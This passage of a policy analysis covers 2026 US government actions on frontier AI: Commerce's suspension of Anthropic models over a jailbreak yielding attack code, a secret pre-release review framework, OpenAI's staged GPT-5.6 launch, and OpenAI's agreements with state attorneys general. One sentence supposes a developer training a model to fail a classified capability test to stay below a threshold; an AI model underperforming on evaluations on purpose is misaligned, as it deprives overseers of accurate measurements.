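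Suppose Anthropic holds a license on the condition that the model does not produce working attack code, and the license guarantees notice and a hearing. A real export license offers less protection, because BIS can revoke it without notice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most other federal agencies normally have to tell a license holder in writing what it did wrong and give it a chance to comply before they suspend the license.

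On the second day, Commerce would write to Anthropic, identifying the condition and describing the attack code. Anthropic could answer that older models write the same code, or that its fix is nearly ready. At the hearing, an official who had not worked on the case could question the researcher and CAISI's testers. The official might then order something narrower than a shutdown, such as turning off the coding tools for new accounts. The official would have to give reasons, which Anthropic could challenge on appeal.

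Ten days is a long time to leave a serious flaw open, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the advance notice when public health, interest or safety requires it. In an emergency, the model could therefore go offline on the first day under either system. The systems would differ in the second week, when Commerce would have to defend the suspension at a hearing instead of negotiating over it in private.

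A hearing would also need a way to judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic has proposed one and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The homework trick would score high on ease of use and ease of discovery if it worked at the first attempt and the researcher had posted it online. But it would score low on the first criterion if older models wrote the same code. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also score low on that criterion, because every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

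These scores would make the government's reactions easier to predict only if Commerce agreed to use them. Commerce might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale written by the companies it is meant to judge.

On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration for many of the protections in this hypothetical license. Their letter, published as the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), asked how a company would receive notice, present technical evidence, get a decision within a set time and appeal. The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. Finally, they asked how the government records its requests for changes to a model, including informal requests, made while raising the possibility of export controls. A good answer to the last question would show whether officials asked for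 Fable's new classifier or Anthropic offered it.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This gave Legion a more direct complaint than most American customers. A company with only American staff lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not check nationalities, but Legion's Canadian developers would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to check.

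Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis for most American sanctions) and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and suspend it while the case continued.

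Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" in a filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). "Existential" is hard to accept, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and the order did not cover older Claude models. Legion's stronger argument was that AI was advancing too quickly for a company to win back the ground it lost during a suspension.

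Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It was negotiating the return of its best products at the time, so it had an obvious reason to stay out of the suit.

The June 26 letter did little for Legion, which wanted Fable. But a week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the whole order, and Legion then dropped the case. No court ruled on whether the government had authority to issue it. Shutzer said afterward that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Officials did have some evidence, the Amazon report, but they never had to show a judge that it justified a worldwide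 restriction.

Anthropic took its separate dispute with the Pentagon to court after the Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk, and won a preliminary injunction in March. In August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Anthropic is still fighting a second designation in an appeals court. The litigation has lasted far longer than the 18-day export dispute, but it has produced a public decision that other companies can cite.

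### What each side gained

Anthropic got both models back online without having to apply for licenses. The timing helped because the company had recently filed for a public share offering, and investors would not have welcomed a long fight with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" and noted that another shutdown was still a risk to the offering.

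The government got a stricter classifier, a promise of earlier access to new models, more information about misuse and some free computing power. It also avoided a ruling on a legal theory with serious weaknesses. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word four weeks after the President signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should seek approval too.

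Customers could use Fable 5 again from July 1, on somewhat different terms. The new classifier sends some routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable through July 7, and needed usage credits after that. Companies that used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them.

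Foreign users of Mythos 5 had less certainty about access. Anthropic no longer needed a license to serve them, but it wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to more American and international partners. It apparently did not feel free to choose those partners alone. The European Union had obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it days later. As of July 2, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said only that the EU would "presumably" regain it.

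The government made no promises to customers, not even to warn them before the next restriction. Spencer Fane therefore advised them to protect themselves by contract. An 18-day suspension is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel. The firm suggested terms that would require a developer to tell customers promptly about any government directive, reduce their fees during a suspension and help them move to another model. This is sensible advice for a large company with lawyers, but a small business that accepts Anthropic's standard terms online probably can't negotiate any of these changes.

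No public report suggests that Commerce has reimposed a license requirement on either model. If it did, users would lose access again, and outsiders would probably notice. They would be much less likely to find out if an official mentioned the clause in a phone call to get Anthropic to change a safeguard or delay a release.

In an interview published on September 2, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." This is the closest the government has come to a public finding that Anthropic kept its commitments. Lutnick did not say what the government had asked for or how his department had checked.

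## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing models before release

The export order against Anthropic restricted two models that were already on sale. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary program under Executive Order 14409 to review models before their release. The executive order is public, but the White House has shown the framework for carrying it out only to companies it invited.

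### The four steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to design the program: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

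1. The agencies develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and they set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
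4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, and everyone else would get it some time after the banks. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If officials find something alarming on the 29th day, they could ask the developer to wait, but nothing in section 3 lets them require a delay.

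A developer may want to know what the government can do with its model during that month, because the NSA looks for software flaws for espionage as well as defense, and a model like Mythos would help with both. The order calls for "use" requirements on the government's access, along with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but it leaves the agencies to write them. Any limits on the NSA are therefore in the unpublished framework.

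Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) leaves every agency with the powers it already had. Commerce could therefore demand an export license for Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Section 5(a) is standard language in executive orders and hardly a threat on its own, but Kessler's warning to developers in July made it one.

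Section 5(c), also standard, gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If the NSA wrongly decided that a model was covered, the developer would have no appeal under the order, but it could refuse to hand over the model because the program is voluntary.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called section 3 the most consequential part of the order for AI developers. The choice of agencies also matters. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that CAISI has no named role. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of those the three lead agencies must consult. Unlike CAISI, the NSA rarely publishes what its testers find.

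The original draft called for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report summarized by SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 with AI executives present, but the signing was called off a few hours beforehand after one of his top advisers and some of the executives objected, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported the next day. With new models arriving every few months, a 90-day review could have taken up much of a model's useful life. The framework's shorter window burdens developers less but gives testers less time to find problems.

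In July the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the program could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

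### GPT-5.6 and its vetted partners

The government tried a similar procedure before the framework existed. In June OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and told them what the model could do, and the officials asked the company to start with a small group of users. On June 26 OpenAI announced a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", with a broader release to follow, according to the statement reproduced in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

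OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post, saying the company had planned an open launch and was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. He did not say what officials were worried about or what would satisfy them.

It is also unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI's statement could mean that it only gave the government a list. But *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, described the partners as entities vetted by the federal government and said that OpenAI had acted under pressure. Officials would have had much less power if they only received the names than if they could strike companies off the list and so decide which American businesses could buy a product. Neither side has published a document that settles this.

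The preview lasted 13 days. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. No order to restrict GPT-5.6 or written permission to release it is publicly known.

A White House official later told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases by private companies. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Until then the developers had decided, through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The official may have been right in the narrow sense that no law required OpenAI to wait. But once OpenAI had agreed to hold the model back at the government's request, it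 needed some sign that the government was satisfied, which in practice worked as an approval.

The Anthropic dispute had left open whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry, a question Lee (2026) raised in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The GPT-5.6 case helped answer it, because two weeks after the export order, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was also waiting for the government.

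A staged release does much less damage than a recall. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 before the preview, so no customer lost a working service, whereas Anthropic's customers had lost one two weeks earlier. A 13-day delay was reasonable if the testers had a real concern, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

### The framework of August 2026

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of August 1 but would not describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so reporters asked why they could not see it. The official replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

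The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*) also names Google as an attendee. Officials told the companies that they would not publish the text, though they planned a public event later that month to promote it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

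Reporters have learned some of the terms from people briefed at these meetings. A court filing, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), summarizes their findings most fully, relying mostly on Axios.

| Subject | Executive order | Reported terms of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security |
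| Open models, whose weights anyone can download | Not mentioned | Excluded, at least for now |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, with the model in a high-security environment and a log of who uses it |
| The developer's own staff | Only a general reference to insider risk | Restricted access to the model during the review |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
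| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose together | Names and selection criteria undisclosed |

If these accounts are right, the framework may be broader than the order because it could cover a model that isn't good at hacking but might pose a risk to national security in another way, such as by helping someone design a pathogen. The framework apparently doesn't define "advanced capabilities" or "risk to national security" clearly, so a developer may not be able to tell whether such a model is covered.

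The restriction on developers' own staff may make it harder to fix the problems that reviewers discover, because engineers normally keep testing and repairing a model until it goes on sale, and most of them could lose access for a month. The restriction is probably meant to stop an employee from stealing or misusing the model before the government has assessed it, which is a sensible worry. How much it hinders repairs depends on whether the framework lets a small repair team keep access, which nobody has reported.

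The exemption for open models is the most debatable of the reported terms. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back, so an early review would seem more useful for these models than for closed ones. But a government that wants American companies to compete with low-cost Chinese open models has a reason not to delay American releases. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, also had input. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption on August 5 in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, and Mitchell reported the same day that officials were considering adding open models later.

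Chinese developers would probably ignore the program. On August 7, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the discussions as saying that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who had analyzed the Anthropic order, said officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

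American allies do not know their status under the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. The White House's September request about British testing followed the sequence in section 3, with Britain in the position of an "other" partner.

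CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework by September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Conner's (2026) article about it, *The Many Open Questions*. The published leaks describe the framework's terms but do not reproduce its text.

### Models reviewed since the order

It is unclear which models have gone through the framework. On July 21 Google said it had let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the agencies had not finished the framework by then. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 seems more likely to have gone through the framework, because the company was working with the government on adding partners after the restricted launch in September.

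Even so, an outsider can't confirm whether the NSA designated Mythos 5.1 as a covered model, or whether its review took 30 days or 10. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. A customer waiting for a delayed model can't tell whether the developer is still working on it or the government still has it.

The terms of a second, related government program are also unpublished. On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the order had called for and that Anthropic had agreed to join. The administration named no participants and cited no statute as the basis for the program. Companies that share information about flaws through it apparently rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and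 a senior official had said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to consider extending the protection without having seen the program's terms.

### The lawsuit for the records

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS. It asked each for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the program, and for the same records on GOLD EAGLE.

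The group also asked for expedited handling, and an agency has ten days to answer such a request. BIS and the Treasury did not reply in that time. The science office told the group to deliver its request another way, and the group did so on August 25. The cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. That is odd, because the White House had finished the document that month and gone over it with a group of companies.

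Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on September 1 in federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30. It also asked for a list of anything the agencies withheld, with reasons. Even if the agencies withheld every record, the list would show which documents exist and who wrote them.

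In its motion for a preliminary injunction, the group argued that the records would soon be worthless. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so several more would have gone through the review by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. The group conceded that judges do not often grant preliminary injunctions in records cases, but cited several who had done so when the documents were relevant to a public debate with a deadline, such as the 2020 census and an impeachment trial.

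The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), showed no ruling on September 2, the day after the filing. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October, two weeks after the date by which the group wanted the records.

The government will struggle to justify withholding the whole text. It can withhold properly classified information, but the White House has said the framework is unclassified. It can also withhold drafts and internal advice, to protect frank discussion among officials. This exemption does not normally cover a final policy that an agency is applying, and the official said on August 3 that the framework was complete. But defenders of the secrecy say the document is still evolving, and Forlini found it unclear after the August 4 meeting whether the companies had seen a finished text. If the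 agencies tell the court it is a draft, they will have to explain what they finished by August 1.

Sharing the draft with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may weaken the government's position further. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers that Indian tribes had sent to a federal department as internal advice, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies commenting on the rules for their own products are in a similar position. The exemption for confidential commercial information is more promising for the government, since it might cover a company's security arrangements, but it seems unlikely to cover the steps of a government review.

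Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a separate request for the framework. He called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records".

Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get only the documents. The judge would not rule on whether the government may run the program, whether OpenAI had a real choice over GPT-5.6, or whether anyone had treated a would-be partner unfairly.

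### Whether the program amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the program is a licensing system in practice. He accepts that no single step created one. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access and has a say in when the public gets it. He considers these roles together equivalent to a license. The export order against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased officials, and OpenAI then agreed to a request it openly disliked.

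Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir explained how a voluntary program could become compulsory without a change to its text. Because the threshold is classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. And because the government helps choose the trusted partners, taking part gives a company a commercial advantage. The first point matters mainly for models near the threshold, since the developer of a model that is clearly better at hacking than Mythos can guess that it is covered. The second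 point seems stronger. A security firm that gets a new model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its clients' software that the competitors can't, and developers want such customers to be among the trusted partners.

The administration answers that the program is voluntary, as section 3(c) makes clear, and that it approves nothing. *AI+ Government* (2026), an Axios newsletter, also quoted a White House official who said in early July that recent work between the government and companies showed that "these processes are delivering results". Both sides can cite GPT-5.6, which reached the public within two weeks and without a formal order, but only after the government had given the go-ahead.

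Legally, the administration is right, because a developer that skips this review breaks no rule, whereas under a true licensing system it would be an offense to release a model without a license. To punish the developer, BIS would need a separate legal basis, and the one it used against Anthropic was weak. In practice, though, few large American developers would want to test this, because even a company that won in court could lose a year to the case. Conner's description therefore fits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google well, but not a Chinese laboratory or, so far, the developer of an open model.

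The arrangement also does not give companies written permission, which is one of the main benefits of holding a license. The officials' reported approval of Fable 5 protected Anthropic for only three days, and the order gives no better protection to a developer that has cooperated fully.

Conner worries most about abuse. He imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and keeps it from the Democrats. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and the order ties early access to secure innovation and critical infrastructure. But outsiders could not detect such favoritism while the list of partners is secret. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants public disclosure and court review of the decision.

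Secrecy can also distort competition by accident. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A start-up that has not read the framework can't design its security to match. Semafor also reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer. Few start-ups will train a covered model soon, so the harm probably falls more on small companies that want to be trusted partners but don't know how to apply.

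### Secret tests and secret procedures

Officials have good reasons to hide the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. The questions might also reveal which kinds of computer systems the NSA thinks are easiest to attack. A foreign intelligence service could use a precise threshold to identify which models are worth stealing.

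These reasons do not apply to most of the procedure. A spy gains very little from learning how many days a review takes, which office a developer should call, or whether a company can respond to the findings before officials decide. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Protect Democracy made the same distinction in its lawsuit, asking only for the text of the framework, the terms and participants, and the criteria for granting access, and not for the benchmark or the threshold.

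The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, has long kept secret the formula that helps it select tax returns for audit, since cheats would otherwise adjust their returns to avoid being selected. But it publishes the steps of an audit, the deadlines and the ways to appeal, and few people think this helps cheats much.

Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is a harder question. If the government named every hospital and power company with early access, attackers would learn where to look for a copy of the model and could guess which organizations had not yet used it to repair their systems. Publishing the names after a delay would avoid much of this risk. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not create this risk, and a rural hospital needs to know them if it wants to apply.

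The other defense that Mitchell reported, that the document is still changing, is weaker. Agencies regularly publish guidance and then revise it, and a developer could plan better with a dated first version than with none. The framework is also not very secret any more. At least six large companies have seen it, including competitors with reason to study one another's positions, and so have some smaller ones. A foreign government could try to get a copy from any of them. Members of Congress, who might have to decide whether to replace the program with a law, have had to rely on newspaper reports.

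## OpenAI's agreements with the Delaware and California attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. In return, they agreed not to oppose a restructuring that would make it easier for OpenAI to raise money. California published its whole agreement. Neither official has special authority over AI, so they relied on their power to supervise charities, which is much older and better defined than the power to control exports of AI models.

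### Why OpenAI needed their cooperation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. A charity has no owners who can sue the directors for giving away its property, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to organize, so that responsibility falls to the state attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta has a similar responsibility in California, where OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets. His agreement with the company, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), cites a state law that covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business in California.

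The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of OpenAI's business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a program of charitable work. OpenAI was under some pressure to finish quickly. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to an analysis from The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

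OpenAI did not need a license from either state, but either attorney general could have sued to stop the deal. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, would probably have asked the state's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, for an injunction. She would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors were abandoning its purpose or accepting too little for its control of the business. Both sides would have called experts to value OpenAI, which had no close equivalent. Courts usually give directors some latitude in such decisions, though less if the directors stand to gain personally, so she could well have lost. But even an unsuccessful suit might have delayed the deal for months, and investors do not like to buy shares in a company whose structure a judge may undo.

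Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the transaction. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussions with the two states, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

Under the final structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose along with the interests of shareholders. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a special class of stock that lets it appoint the company's directors.

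### The promises and their legal force

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a six-page memorandum on October 27, 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, after securing largely the same promises as conditions. Most of the promises concern corporate governance, but several directly concern model releases. The promises differ in legal form, which affects what anyone could do about a breach.

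| Promise | Legal form | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | A provision in the company's charter | The Foundation can remove directors or sue as a shareholder |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | A contract between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation can sue the company |
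| The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | A power the committee already had, confirmed in the memorandum | California can sue the Foundation if it takes the power away |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control | A term of the memorandum | California can sue for the notice, or use the 21 days to prepare a suit against the change |
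| The information OpenAI gave Bonta was accurate and left out nothing material | A condition of his promise not to object | Bonta can object after all |

If the committee voted to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, the Foundation could sue the company under their contract. The Foundation's board would have to decide to sue, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Bonta is not a party to that contract, but he could sue the Foundation in San Francisco's Superior Court, the venue designated in the memorandum, or argue that its directors had failed in their duties to the charity.

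If the committee approved the same model because a rival was about to launch something similar, OpenAI would still have kept its promise on paper, because the memorandum gives the committee the power to stop a release but no duty to use it. To win, an attorney general would have to prove that the members had put the company's commercial interests ahead of the mission, and few committees would record that they had done so.

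The memorandum also binds only the Foundation and the attorney general, not the company. It includes a promise, for example, that the company will publish an annual report on progress toward the mission. If no report appeared, California would have to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary publish one.

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project takes safety seriously and is close to building highly capable AI first. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and says it describes the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that this commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. A court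 could probably order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website, but not to help a competitor.

### What the officials kept, and what the public can read

California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed in a memorandum with OpenAI that he "shall not object" to the restructuring. This promise covers only the transaction OpenAI described to him, and the memorandum does not limit either side in any other litigation. In the final clause, he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Read literally, this would cancel his promise, so it presumably means all rights except the right to object. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings also kept the option of going to court, and told reporters that her office was "not shy" about doing so.

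Bonta's reserved rights are broad, but OpenAI has more protection than Anthropic has under the Commerce Department's June 30 letter. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a judge rather than Bonta decides any dispute over a breach.

The published text also settles what OpenAI promised, because one clause excludes any other understanding between the parties on the subject, "oral or otherwise". Outsiders therefore do not have to reconcile two lists of commitments, as they do in Anthropic's case. A critic of OpenAI can quote a numbered paragraph and ask whether the company has followed it, but nobody outside Anthropic and the federal government can do this in Anthropic's case.

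The committee's authority comes partly from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also private, although California was due to receive a copy. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". An outsider could not say, for example, whether the committee would have to approve a contract to supply a model to the military.

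### Objections and reasons for settling

Many critics wanted the attorneys general to block the restructuring. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition, saying it contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. When OpenAI revised its plan in May, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission. The October terms met this objection for safety and security decisions, but not for decisions in other areas, such as lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict.

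Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The nonprofit's board tried to in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. That episode supports Weissman's view of how the control works in practice, and the overlap between the boards of the nonprofit and the business makes another attempt less likely.

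Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and the other members of Not For Private Gain were more positive. They thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, and they considered the committee's approval right the most important change. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which they noted could give the people overseeing safety a reason to prefer speed.

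Jennings said the agreement would let OpenAI "remain a global innovator" while strengthening the guardrails on its technology. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment from OpenAI to stay in California. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state. These are understandable concerns for an elected official, but they have little to do with protecting a charity, and they gave Bonta a reason not to push OpenAI too hard.

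The best argument for settling is that the attorneys general got terms a court might never have ordered. A judge who found the price too low could have stopped the deal or demanded more shares for the nonprofit, but would probably not have given the chair of a safety committee the right to attend the company's board meetings, as the two agreements do.

### Musk's lawsuit over the same restructuring

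Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued the company and Altman in federal court in 2024. He wanted much more than the attorneys general obtained. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, might have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He also asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company.

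Musk first had to establish that he could sue. In California, a private person can sometimes enforce a charity's obligations as a "relator", acting for the state with the attorney general's permission. Musk applied and the attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk controls a competing AI company, so a state had good reason to hesitate before letting him sue in its name. He argued instead that his own donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce.

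The court never decided who was right. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. The jury's role was only advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). She had earlier refused to dismiss the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about when the alleged breach happened. OpenAI dated it to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 (Daily Journal).

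California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have faced fewer initial obstacles to suing than Musk did. He did not have to prove that he had donated anything, and California law gives him ten years to sue people who hold charitable assets. But he could choose not to sue, and the public had no practical way to make him. Musk's case shows that a private plaintiff can do little in that situation, even one who can afford years of litigation.

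The trial produced the best public evidence of whether OpenAI's safety committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that requests for more information had delayed other releases and that the company had not resisted. This counts against Weissman's claim that the control is illusory. But a committee with the authority to halt a release should not have to request a delay, and Kolter did not say which models he meant or what was wrong with them. The public might not have learned this without Musk's lawsuit.

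### The promises under strain

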